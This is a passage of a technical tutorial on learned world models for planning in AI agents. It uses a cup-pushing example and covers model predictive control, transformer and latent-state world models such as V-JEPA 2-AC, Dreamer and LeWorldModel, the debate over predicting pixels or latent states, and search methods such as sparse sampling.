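# Learned world models for planning in AI agents

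## What is a learned world model, and how does an agent plan with one?

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen if an agent acts in a given way. An agent here is any system that repeatedly acts in an environment and registers the results, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car or a program that plays a video game. The network learns from recordings of what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw next, without anyone programming in the rules of the environment. Once trained, it lets the agent predict the results of actions before taking them, which helps most where real mistakes are time-consuming, expensive or dangerous.

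Most of the vocabulary comes from control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards how to act. The example of a cup on a table is enough to introduce these terms.

A robot has to move a cup from position 2 to position 4 on a table with five positions, numbered 0 to 4. At each step the robot can push left, wait or push right, and a push normally moves the cup one place. A wall closes off the left end, so a left push at position 0 does nothing. The right end is open, so a cup pushed past position 4 falls off the table. Position 5 represents the fallen cup, which the robot can't recover.

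The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, including the cup's position and whether the table is wet. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors pick up, such as a camera image that shows the cup but not the water. An *action* is one of the three moves, and the *history* is the ordered record of observations and actions so far. A *reward* is a number that scores a single step for the task. A *policy* is a rule, usually a trained network, that maps the history to the next action. The *horizon*, written H, is the number of steps ahead that a plan or prediction covers.

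In a *rollout*, the world model predicts the outcome of an action, then uses that outcome as the starting point for predicting the result of the next action, and so on. Many papers also call a run in the real environment a rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" for real sequences and "rollout" for imagined ones, which reduces confusion.

### The decision problem in one line

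The standard description of such a task has a forbidding name, the partially observable Markov decision process, and a fairly simple content. The environment is in some state. The agent acts, and the state changes, partly by chance, in a way that depends only on the present state and the action (this is the "Markov" part). The agent receives a reward and an observation, which may reveal only some of the new state, and then it chooses again. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible in total. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, builds the whole subject up from this starting point. With the symbols for different tasks and environments left out, Zhu's version reads:

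$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\quad o_t\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t)$$

The letters s, o, a and r stand for state, observation, action and reward, h for the history, π for the policy and T for the number of steps in the whole episode. The sign ∼ means "is a random draw from". The policy takes the history as input because a single observation may not contain enough information. For example, a single photograph of the cup may not show that the table is wet, but an earlier push that sent the cup too far is good evidence that it is.

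A world model is a learned approximation of p, the true behaviour of the environment, which the agent does not know. The most direct form is a network with weights θ that gives a probability, $p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$, to each possible next observation $o_{t+1}$, given the history $h_t$ and the action $a_t$. Developers split a record of interaction into examples, each with a history, an action and the observation that followed, and adjust θ until the network gives those observations a high probability.

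Many models compress the history into a latent state, a vector of numbers $z_t$, and predict the next vector from the current one and the action, rather than predicting raw images. Zhu cautions against mistaking this vector for the true state of the environment, and adds that good prediction does not prove the vector useful. For example, an encoder that turned every history into the same constant would make the next latent state perfectly predictable but useless for planning.

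Planning depends on the action in the formula. A network trained on video alone can learn what usually happens next, averaged over whatever the people in the videos did. That average is little help in predicting how the result of pushing the cup would differ from the result of leaving it where it is.

### Acting from a policy, and planning

A policy alone maps the history to an action. The simplest way to get one is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce the actions of human demonstrators. The resulting policy is quick to run. But as Zhu points out, the network trains on situations the demonstrators got into and then has to act in situations that result from its own actions, and nothing in the method pushes it past the quality of the demonstrations. A good policy may well contain some implicit knowledge of consequences, but it has no separate part that can be queried about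 what would happen if the agent acted differently.

To plan, the agent uses its world model to predict the results of several action sequences, then chooses among them by their predicted outcomes. This adds computation each time the agent chooses. However, the goal can change without any retraining, because it is defined in the rule that scores outcomes, and the world model only predicts them.

World models have two main uses. When planning at decision time, an agent uses the model to compare candidate action sequences before it acts. When training in imagination, it trains a policy on rollouts from the model instead of real experience, and the policy then chooses actions without a search.

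Planning at decision time amounts to an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}}\ \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[S(z_{t+1},\dots,z_{t+H})\big]$$

The agent looks for the sequence of H actions whose rollout has the best expected score S. The score might be the sum of predicted rewards. In Zhu's example, it measures how close the last predicted latent state is to the goal's latent state.

For the cup, the score is minus the distance to position 4 after the last step, or −10 if the cup falls. A fall needs its own score because position 5 is only one place from the goal, so distance alone would give a cup on the floor the same score as a cup at position 3.

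With a horizon of three there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sequences, few enough to try them all. If the world model predicts one place per push, they come out like this:

| Predicted final position | Number of sequences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 1 | 6 | −3 |
| 2 | 7 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 (goal) | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (fallen) | 1 | −10 |

The three winners each consist of two right pushes and one wait, in some order. The sequence that loses the cup is three right pushes. Some rule has to break the tie, so let the planner prefer fewer pushes and, after that, earlier ones. It settles on push right, push right, wait. (Each extra step of horizon triples the number of sequences, so trying them all soon stops being an option.)

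### The MPC loop

The agent could now carry out all three actions without observing the results in between, but most planners use a more careful method called model predictive control (MPC). Control engineers developed it for systems whose behaviour they already knew. With a learned world model in place of the known equations, MPC works as follows.

1. The agent takes in the latest observation, adds it to the history and computes the current latent state.
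2. The planner proposes candidate action sequences, each H steps long.
3. The world model produces a rollout for each candidate.
4. The planner scores the rollouts and keeps the best sequence.
5. The agent executes the first action of that sequence, or the first few, and drops the rest.
6. A new observation arrives, and the loop starts over from step 1, again looking H steps ahead.

Discarding most of a plan after its first step helps when something goes wrong. Suppose there is water under the cup, and the first push moves it two places instead of one, to 4 instead of the predicted 3. An agent that stuck to its plan would push again and knock the cup off the table. The other two winning sequences would have ended the same way, since each also has a second push after the first.

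With MPC, the agent first observes that the cup is at 4, and the planner runs through another 27 sequences from there. This time 14 end with the cup on the floor and four end with it at the goal. Of those four, the sequence with the fewest pushes is to wait three times, so the robot waits and the cup stays at 4.

Replanning corrected the starting point of the next search but didn't change the world model, which still predicted that each push would move the cup one place. Suppose the whole table is wet, so every push moves the cup two places, and the cup starts at 1. The first push takes it to 3. The planner then works from the correct position, predicts that one more push will reach the goal, and pushes the cup off the table. A model that made proper use of the history might have avoided this, because the first slip was evidence of water. Replanning also can't help when an error is irreversible.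 If the cup had started at 3, a single slip would have sent it to the floor before the agent had observed anything unusual.

In 1990, Thrun, Möller and Linden described a learned version of this loop in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*. They trained a network to predict the next state and reward, then chained copies of it together, one for each step of the plan. They improved an initial plan by gradient descent, adjusting each action in the direction that raised the predicted reward. The agent carried out the first action, then repeated the procedure. Their main test was a simulated robot arm that had to reach a rolling ball. An arm that only closed the distance at each step would trail behind the ball, but with four steps of look-ahead it took a short cut to where the ball was heading. When they changed the scoring rule to favor approaching the ball from above, the arm did so without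 further training of the networks.

Thrun and colleagues also noted that their planner ignores effects that occur after the last step of the plan. Every later planner of this kind shares this weakness. For example, a robot that plans two steps ahead cannot account for a fall three steps away. Thrun and colleagues suggested varying the planning horizon with the model's accuracy, since looking far ahead with a poor model is of little use.

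### Where the idea came from

Accounts of world models usually start with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. It could then try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. His example was designing a bridge by thinking instead of building one bridge after another and sending a train over each. The model need not look like the thing it models. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers, worked because it combined oscillations the way tides do. Craik also expected any such model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the original.

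Two lines of work built learning machines on this idea in 1990, and neither of the papers below cites the other. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Schmidhuber paired two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step. One predicted the agent's next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals. The other chose the actions, and learned by tracing predicted pain back through the first network to the weights that had led to it. The results were mixed. On one version of a pole-balancing task, the best runs used an exact mathematical model instead of a learned one. Schmidhuber also described a problem he called deadlock, in which the controller keeps repeating one action, so the model never learns what the other actions would do.

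The other line was Dyna, which Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* tested on a small maze. After every real step, the system also learned from hypothetical steps generated by its world model. With 100 hypothetical steps per real step, it had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip, far sooner than it did with none. This is an early form of training in imagination. Sutton called it a kind of planning too, although the system compared only single steps, whose results gradually spread through its estimates, and never whole action sequences.

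Ha and Schmidhuber did much to popularize the phrase "world model" with *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 runs of a car-racing game with random actions, then trained one network to compress each image and a second to predict the next compressed image. Finally, they trained a small controller, with only 867 adjustable numbers, to drive using the compressed images and the second network's memory. It averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. A controller that saw the compressed images without the memory averaged 632. Neither controller planned by comparing candidate action sequences. In a second experiment, with a shooting game, the controller trained entirely inside the model's rollouts and then worked in the real game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the first time that such latent "dreaming" worked at scale from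 pixels, but traces the design to 1990 and treats the tools as the new part.

Since then the term has spread well beyond agents. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a narrow meaning, a learned transition function and a reward predictor, with a much broader one that includes general-purpose simulators. OpenAI's video generator Sora started an argument over whether such systems count as world models, and people now use the term for video generators that no agent plans with. A robot can't work out which push to avoid just from a convincing video of a cup sliding off a table.

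Zhu describes getting actions from a video model by adding an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action would lead from one predicted frame to the next. Training this network still requires some recordings with labelled actions, and the video model may predict changes that no action available to the agent could cause.

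## How do transformers and other sequence models learn what actions will do?

A recording of an agent alternates between observations and actions. A world model learns from it by predicting each observation from the observations and actions before it, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. Like language models, most recent world models use a kind of network called a transformer. A transformer passes a sequence of vectors, called *tokens*, through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with information from other tokens.

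### One training example, step by step

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for a robot arm. "AC" stands for "action-conditioned". Each training example starts as a four-second clip of a person steering the arm by remote control.

1. The training program samples the clip at four frames per second, which gives 16 frames of 256 × 256 pixels. Each frame comes with seven numbers that describe the arm: three for the position of its hand, three for the hand's orientation and one for the gripper.
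2. The program computes each action as the change in those seven numbers from one frame to the next, so 16 frames give 15 actions.
3. An encoder network turns each frame into a 16 × 16 grid of vectors, with 1,408 numbers in each vector. The encoder learned from internet video beforehand, and its weights no longer change.
4. For each step, the program lines up one token for the action, one for the arm and 256 for the frame. The 15 steps that have a next frame come to 3,870 tokens.
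5. Another network, the predictor, processes the whole line and outputs, for each step, a predicted grid for the frame that follows.
6. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, measures how far each predicted grid is from the encoder's grid for the real next frame.

The clips don't need labels for the task, the reward or whether the attempt succeeded. The encoder turns each frame into features that are easier to predict and compare. The resulting latent state is a grid of 360,448 numbers, which makes it larger than the frame, with its 196,608 colour values.

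The predictor uses *causal* attention, so each token can draw only on tokens from its own step and earlier steps. Without this restriction, the network could copy the next frame from its input instead of predicting it. The restriction also lets a single pass produce 15 predictions, each from a history one step longer than the last. In a recording of the cup on the wet table, for example, the network can use the first slip to predict the result of the second push.

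Some models attach the action to every image vector rather than giving it a token of its own, and others use it to rescale the numbers inside each layer of the predictor. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) writes actions out in English, as in "move 2 left and 4 up", and uses a small language model as the predictor. This let the researchers train one model on several robots and simulators whose action numbers mean different things. Rephrasing the instructions at test time lowered the average planning score by 6.8 points for a version trained only on robot and simulator recordings, but by less than one point for a version also trained on captioned videos and edited images.

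### Training on true past states or on predictions

In *teacher forcing*, the network always predicts the next step from the true past, even if its previous prediction was wrong. For the example above, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{teacher}}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\big\|\hat z_{k+1}-z_{k+1}\big\|_1$$

Here $z_{k+1}$ is the encoder's grid for the real frame, $\hat z_{k+1}$ is the predicted grid, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between them. Teacher forcing is fast because the true frames are all available at once, so the network can process every step in parallel.

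In planning, however, there are no true future frames, so the model has to use its own predictions as inputs. Suppose a model overestimates every push of the cup by 0.2 places, and the recording shows the cup moving from 1 to 2 to 3. With teacher forcing, the model predicts 2.2 from the true position 1, then 3.2 from the true position 2, so each error is 0.2. In a rollout, it makes the second prediction from 2.2 and gets 3.4, an error of 0.4 that the loss under teacher forcing doesn't measure.

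Assran and colleagues therefore added a second term, which runs the model for two steps on its own output and compares the result with the real third frame:

$$L_{\text{rollout}}=\big\|P(a_1,a_2;\,s_1,z_1)-z_3\big\|_1$$

P is the predictor, and $s_1$ is the arm's state in the first frame. Terver, Yang and colleagues found in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025) that longer rollouts in training aren't always better. In simulators, planning worked best after training on two-step rollouts and got worse with longer ones. On recordings of real robots, six steps worked best. They attribute this to a trade-off in which longer training rollouts make single predictions from true inputs slightly less accurate but make the predictor less prone to amplify errors in its input. On real-robot data, the reduced error amplification outweighed the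 lost accuracy.

### Pixels, tokens, latent states or rewards

V-JEPA 2-AC predicts a latent state, but a model could also predict the whole observation. The simplest loss for pixels is the squared difference between the predicted and the real image, $\|\hat o_{t+1}-o_{t+1}\|^2$. This works poorly when more than one outcome is possible. If a cup on the edge of the table might either fall or stay, the image with the lowest expected squared error shows a faint cup in both places. Diffusion models avoid this blur by starting from random noise and removing it in several passes, which takes more time than a single pass but gives one sharp image of one possible outcome per run.

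Another way to predict observations is to turn each image into a short list of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, as in a language model. The network then gives a probability to every possible token, and training raises the probability of the tokens that really came next. For a frame of K tokens, $x^1$ to $x^K$, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{token}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_\theta\big(x^i_{t+1}\mid x^{1}_{t+1},\dots,x^{i-1}_{t+1},\,h_t,\,a_t\big)$$

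The Trajectory Transformer (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) worked on numbers such as joint angles, not images. It sorted each number into a bin, treated the bin as a token, and learned to continue sequences of states, actions and rewards. The same network could then propose actions and predict their results. IRIS (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2023) applied this approach to Atari games. It compressed each frame to 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512 and used a transformer to predict the next frame's tokens, the reward and whether the game had ended. A policy then trained on the predicted gameplay.

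Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2020, combines a latent state with the reconstruction of images. Its network is recurrent and keeps a memory vector $m_t$, where a transformer would look back over the whole sequence. At every step it makes two estimates of the latent state $z_t$. One uses only the memory, which already includes the last action. The other also uses the new frame. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) sets out the loss of DreamerV3, the 2023 version. In slightly simplified form it is:

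$$L=-\log p_\theta(o_t\mid m_t,z_t)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q_\theta(z_t\mid m_t,o_t)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(z_t\mid m_t)\big]$$

The first term is small if a decoder can rebuild the frame from the latent state. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so minimizing the second term, weighted by β, brings the two estimates closer together. Once they agree, the model can generate rollouts without frames, and Dreamer trains its policy in these rollouts. The full loss also includes terms for rewards and whether the episode continues.

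A model can also predict only rewards and *values*, without predicting observations. A value is the total reward to expect from a state onwards. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, works this way. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) groups it with TD-MPC, a family of models for controlling simulated bodies, because both shape their latent states around what the task rewards. Such a model doesn't need to represent the colour of the cup if colour never affects the reward. But if the task changes to sorting cups by colour, the model may lack that information.

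### Why latent prediction can collapse

When a model predicts latent states, the encoder produces the target as well as the input. If both networks are free to change, training can end in a useless solution called *representation collapse*, in which the encoder gives every frame the same vector and the loss is zero. This can't happen when a model predicts pixels, because the target is the real image, which training can't alter.

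V-JEPA 2-AC avoids collapse by freezing its encoder, but the encoder's own training also had to avoid it. The encoder was trained on video with patches removed, and predicted the latent vectors of the missing patches. The targets came from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights were not trained directly but were a slow-moving average of the first copy's. This method works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity, and that the theory behind it remains limited. Reconstructing the image, as Dreamer does, also prevents collapse, because a decoder can't rebuild different frames from one constant vector. Predicting rewards prevents it too, at least for details that affect the reward.

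Maes and colleagues wanted to train the encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, without reconstruction or rewards. An earlier model of this kind, PLDM, needed a loss with seven terms and six weights to tune. LeWorldModel has two terms and one weight:

$$L=\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Z is a batch of latent vectors, and SIGReg measures how far the batch is from an even, bell-shaped cloud. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions would be hard, so SIGReg projects the vectors onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the results along each one follow a standard bell curve. The Cramér-Wold theorem guarantees that a cloud with the right shape in every direction has the right shape overall. A collapsed encoder does very badly on this test because all its vectors land on a single point.

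The weight λ needs only rough tuning. On one test task, the success rate stayed above 80% for values from 0.01 to 0.2 but fell sharply at 0.5, where the term enforcing a bell shape outweighed the prediction term.

### Two latent models put to the test

V-JEPA 2-AC is the larger of the two. Its encoder has about a billion weights and was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Its predictor has about 300 million weights and was trained on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from the public Droid dataset. Assran and colleagues then used the model to control robot arms in two labs that don't appear in those recordings.

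They set each task by giving the robot a photograph of the desired result. The planner searched for the action whose predicted latent state was closest to the photograph's latent state, carried it out and planned again. They compared the planner with Octo, a policy trained on over a million robot trajectories and then on all of Droid. Each figure below averages ten trials in each lab.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
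|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The large gaps in the table are convincing, but with 20 trials per figure, the small ones could be due to chance. Pick-and-place also required less long-range planning than the task's name suggests, because the robot received photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one, and switched between them on a fixed schedule. In the comparison for which the search settings are known, the planner looked only one step ahead. The model was also sensitive to camera position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout.

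LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million weights, and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. It summarises each frame in just 192 numbers. Maes and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of four simulated tasks. In Two-Room, a dot must go through a door into another room. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must reach a target pose. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube to a target position. The data consist of 20,000 expert episodes for Push-T and 10,000 episodes for each of the other tasks.

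A plan covers five predictions, each spanning five basic actions, so it reaches 25 steps ahead. On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026), which introduces a variant that predicts several steps at once, lists success rates for all four tasks. The list includes DINO-WM, a latent model that, like V-JEPA 2-AC, relies on a frozen encoder. DINO-WM's encoder was trained on about 124 million images.

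| Model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% |
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |

Two-Room is the simplest of the four tasks, but the only one on which LeWorldModel comes last. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg causes this, because the latent states of a world with so little variety can't easily spread across 192 dimensions. Yet they could read the dot's position from LeWorldModel's latent states as accurately as from PLDM's, so the problem must lie in how the latent space arranges that information, in the predictor or in the search.

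These percentages depend heavily on how the test is set up, so only scores from the same set of tests are worth comparing. For Push-T, Maes and colleagues took the goal from 25 steps after the start in the same recording and allowed 50 steps to reach it. Song and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel for their own version of the test and got 59.4%. DINO-WM's score on Push-T is 92% in the LeWorldModel paper, 74% in Gao and Xu's list, and about 66% both in Song and colleagues' tests and in Terver and colleagues' tests. Some of this variation may come from whether the model also received the agent's position as an input.

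### Which design choices matter for planning

Terver and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison. They started from DINO-WM and changed one component at a time, always keeping the encoder frozen. The best settings for simulated navigation differed from those for real robot arms:

| Component | Simulated navigation | Real robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | DINOv2, small | DINOv3, large |
| Layers in the predictor | 6 | 12 |
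| Longest rollout in training | 2 steps | 6 steps |
| Frames of history in training | 3 | 5 |

The DINO encoders, which learned from still images, clearly beat the V-JEPA encoders, which learned from video. This is surprising for a task about motion. Terver and colleagues think this is because DINO separates objects more sharply, so moving an object changes only a few of the vectors in the grid and the predictor has less to learn.

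History mattered for a simple reason. One frame shows where things are but not how fast they are moving, and models that trained with two frames did much better than models that trained with one. Very long histories hurt, partly because fewer of the recordings were long enough to use. Readings of the arm's own joints and position helped too. Without them, the arm in one simulator got close to its goal and then wavered around it, because the last small movements barely changed the image. (The final model for real arms left these readings out, since the simulator used to test it records them differently.)

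Larger networks did not improve results in the simulators but steadily improved them on real recordings. The method of feeding actions into the predictor affected results only slightly on average. Using the actions to rescale the numbers in every layer worked best overall, but not on every task.

The model that combined the best settings beat DINO-WM on all eight tests. It also beat V-JEPA 2-AC on two of the three tests they shared and matched it, within the margin of error, on the third. Terver and colleagues used a retrained V-JEPA 2-AC because they had found and fixed a bug in its rollout loss. They also ran a small test of whether each model had learned what actions do. They gave each model the same image of a gripper around a cup, followed by a command either to close and move up or to open and move up. Only the first should lift the cup. Their model predicted the difference better than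 the other two did, although they judged this by looking at a few decoded images.

Terver and colleagues also note that a model can produce accurate rollouts and still fail at planning. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* that the reverse also happens. They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three very simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. They ran each model forward under a recorded series of actions, then compared the predicted latent states with those the encoder computed from the real frames. When trained on images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps.

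Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict rewards and values or propose actions, and planned with its latent predictions alone. Performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, because the removed parts had been making up for a poor model of the dynamics. It dropped much less in versions that received exact positions and speeds instead of images, which suggests that estimating speed from images is a large part of the difficulty.

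### The dispute over what to predict

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel papers, is the best-known opponent of predicting whole observations. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which both models use. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models: Enabling the Next AI Revolution*, he argued that a generative model has to predict every detail of its data, including unpredictable noise. He accepts that this works for text, which consists of a limited set of symbols, but argues that it doesn't work for video or other sensor data. He advised researchers to abandon generative models altogether.

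In an example from Assran and colleagues, a pixel loss penalises a model for misplacing any blade in a field of grass, although no robot needs to know where each blade is. A latent model can leave the grass out and use its capacity for the object moving through the field. There is some evidence that latent models do ignore appearances in this way. Maes and colleagues measured LeWorldModel's prediction error when something impossible happened. The error rose sharply when an object suddenly changed position but only slightly when it changed colour.

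The main argument for predicting full observations is that a developer can't know in advance which details a later task will need. Colour, for example, may not matter until an agent has to sort cubes by colour. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) makes a similar argument against models such as IRIS, which compress each frame to a few tokens and may lose small but important features, such as the ball in many Atari games, which is only a few pixels wide. The paper's agent, DIAMOND, trained inside a diffusion model that generates full frames. On a benchmark that allows only a short period of real play, it averaged 1.46 times the human score, a record at the time for agents trained entirely inside a world model.

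LeWorldModel shows that latent states can lose details. When Maes and colleagues trained a small network to read the angle of the robot's hand from the model's latent states in the Cube task, the network's estimates had a correlation of only 0.21 with the true angle, compared with 0.92 for DINO-WM. DINO-WM also predicts latent states, so latent prediction itself isn't the cause. The amount and variety of the encoder's training data seem to matter more.

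Another advantage of generated frames is that people can look at them. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes the lack of readable output as the main drawback of the JEPA approach. If a planner picks a bad action because of a wrong prediction, an engineer can learn little from a list of 192 numbers. Training a decoder afterwards to turn latent states into images, only for inspection, partly solves this problem. *LePlanner* (2026) did this for two tasks and warned that the two decoders were not equally reliable. A decoded image may look wrong because of an error in the decoder rather than in the prediction.

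Direct comparisons mostly favour latent prediction for planning. Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a large video generator from Nvidia, to control their robot. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, even though the planner tried ten times as many candidates with the latter. With Cosmos, the robot reached the target position in 80% of trials, but it never grasped a cup or picked up and placed anything. But the two models differ in size, training data and much else, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the prediction target alone.

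Song and colleagues came closer to a fair test by training a latent model and a diffusion model of similar size on the same data, with the same encoder and the same English instructions. The latent model reached a planning score of 59.4% within 12 hours of training, against 48.0% for the diffusion model, and planned 13.9 times faster than the diffusion model did at its more accurate setting. Both models predicted DINOv3 features rather than raw pixels, so the test compares a single direct prediction with gradual removal of noise. Maes also co-authored this paper, so both this comparison and the one with Cosmos come from people who build latent models.

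In the same paper, Song and colleagues retrained several older models without rewards and averaged their planning scores over five simulated tasks. LeWorldModel, which predicts latent states, scored 28.1%; DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, 30.2%; and IRIS, which predicts tokens, 26.0%. The latent models with a frozen DINO encoder scored between 62% and 65%. On these tasks, a good encoder trained elsewhere made far more difference than the choice between predicting latent states, images or tokens.

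Smaller experiments isolate the target's effect better, but their results conflict. When Maes and colleagues added image reconstruction to LeWorldModel's loss, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%, though results varied a good deal between training runs. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), which used noisy observations of a point being moved around a plane, the advantage of latent prediction grew with the amount of noise and the number of steps. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), by contrast, a robot policy trained in imagination improved more when the world model had also learned to reconstruct images. The paper suggests that a planner benefits from a compact summary, while a policy can use the extra detail to learn which action suits each situation. This explanation is plausible but incomplete,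 because *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* replaces reconstruction with latent prediction in a Dreamer agent, whose policy also trains in imagination, and presents the change as an improvement.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) keeps a decoder, so the model still produces video, but also trains the encoder to make its latent states easy to predict. This cut the error in predicting the next latent state by 80%. The extra objective needed a large enough weight to improve long rollouts, but too large a weight kept it from improving image quality.

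## How can a planner choose among too many action sequences to try?

Even with a perfect world model, the planner still has a search problem, because the number of candidate action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With three possible actions at each step, there are 3^H sequences of H steps. The three-step plan for the cup needed only 27 rollouts. At a million rollouts per second, trying all of the roughly 3.5 billion 20-step sequences would take almost an hour, and trying all the 40-step sequences would take about 385,000 years.

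Real robots have far more choices at each step. In Push-T, an action is two numbers that set how far the pusher moves in each direction, so a 30-step plan has 60 numbers. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10^60 possible plans.

A plan can also branch, as in "push, then wait if the cup has slipped and push again if it hasn't". If each action can lead to two possible observations, a five-step plan has to specify one action for the first step, two for the second, then four, eight and 16, which makes 31 choices. With three possible actions, there are 243 fixed five-step sequences but 3^31 branching plans, or about 6 × 10^14. MPC usually searches only the fixed sequences and compensates by replanning after each observation. However, a planner that compares fixed sequences assigns no value to a gentle test push whose only use is to reveal whether the table is wet.

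### When states repeat

For the cup, dynamic programming is much faster than trying every sequence. Many sequences pass through the same positions, so the planner can work backwards from the end of the plan, calculating the best possible score from each position once and reusing it.

With no steps left, each position has its own score, such as −1 for position 3 and −10 for a fallen cup. With one step left, the planner evaluates the three actions at each of the six positions by looking up the score of the position each action leads to. From position 3, for example, a right push leads to the goal, so the best score is 0. The planner records the best scores in a new table, uses that table to evaluate the actions with two steps left, and repeats the process for each additional step. A 40-step plan takes 6 × 3 × 40 = 720 evaluations. Branching adds little work if the agent can always observe where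 the cup is. If every action had two possible outcomes, the planner would average two scores in each evaluation instead of looking up one.

The method fails with learned latent states because they almost never repeat. Two routes that bring the cup to the same position usually produce slightly different vectors, and the planner would have to treat each one as a new state. Grouping similar vectors doesn't solve the problem by itself, because there can still be too many groups. LeWorldModel's latent state has 192 numbers, so dividing each number's range in half would give 2^192 groups, or about 6 × 10^57.

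### Sparse sampling

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) proposed a method that works even if no state ever repeats. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. A learned world model can serve as the simulator, although the proof assumes an accurate one.

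1. From the current state, the planner simulates each of the k available actions C times, which gives kC next states.
2. It does the same from each of those states, and continues until the tree of possible futures is H levels deep.
3. It gives the states at the bottom a value of zero.
4. Working upwards, it estimates the value of each action as the reward plus the average value of the C states that followed. The value of a state is the value of its best action.
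5. The agent takes the best action at the top of the tree, observes the result and builds a new tree.

In symbols, the estimate in step 4 is:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\max_{a'}\hat Q_{h-1}(s'_i,a')$$

Here h is the number of levels left and $s'_1$ to $s'_C$ are the sampled next states. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less and the planner can ignore those beyond some depth.

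The running time is O((kC)^H), regardless of the number of states, which can even be infinite. The planner needs only a good estimate of the average value, and a small sample can provide that even though it gives a poor picture of everything that might happen next.

The guarantee still requires too much computation to be practical. With three actions, rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, no plan can earn more than 10 in total. To guarantee a result within 1 of the best possible total, the formulas in the proof require a tree 79 levels deep, with about 56 billion samples of every action at every state. A planner might do well with far fewer samples, but without the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the computation, such as sampling less at deeper levels or replacing the zeros at the bottom of the tree with estimates of each state's value.

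None of this removes the exponential growth with the horizon, and Kearns and colleagues proved that no planner can avoid it in general. Their proof uses a tree in which every state has two actions, so a horizon of H steps leads to 2^H states at the bottom, or about a trillion when H is 40. One of these, chosen at random, gives a reward, and all other states give nothing. Visiting the wrong branches provides no clue about where the reward is, so a planner needs on the order of 2^H simulator calls to find it.

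Real tasks are usually easier than this because they contain hints about which actions to try. For example, if a push nearly reaches the goal, a slightly longer one will probably reach it. Practical planners are fast because they assume some kind of hint exists, and they fail when there is none.

### Random shooting and the cross-entropy method

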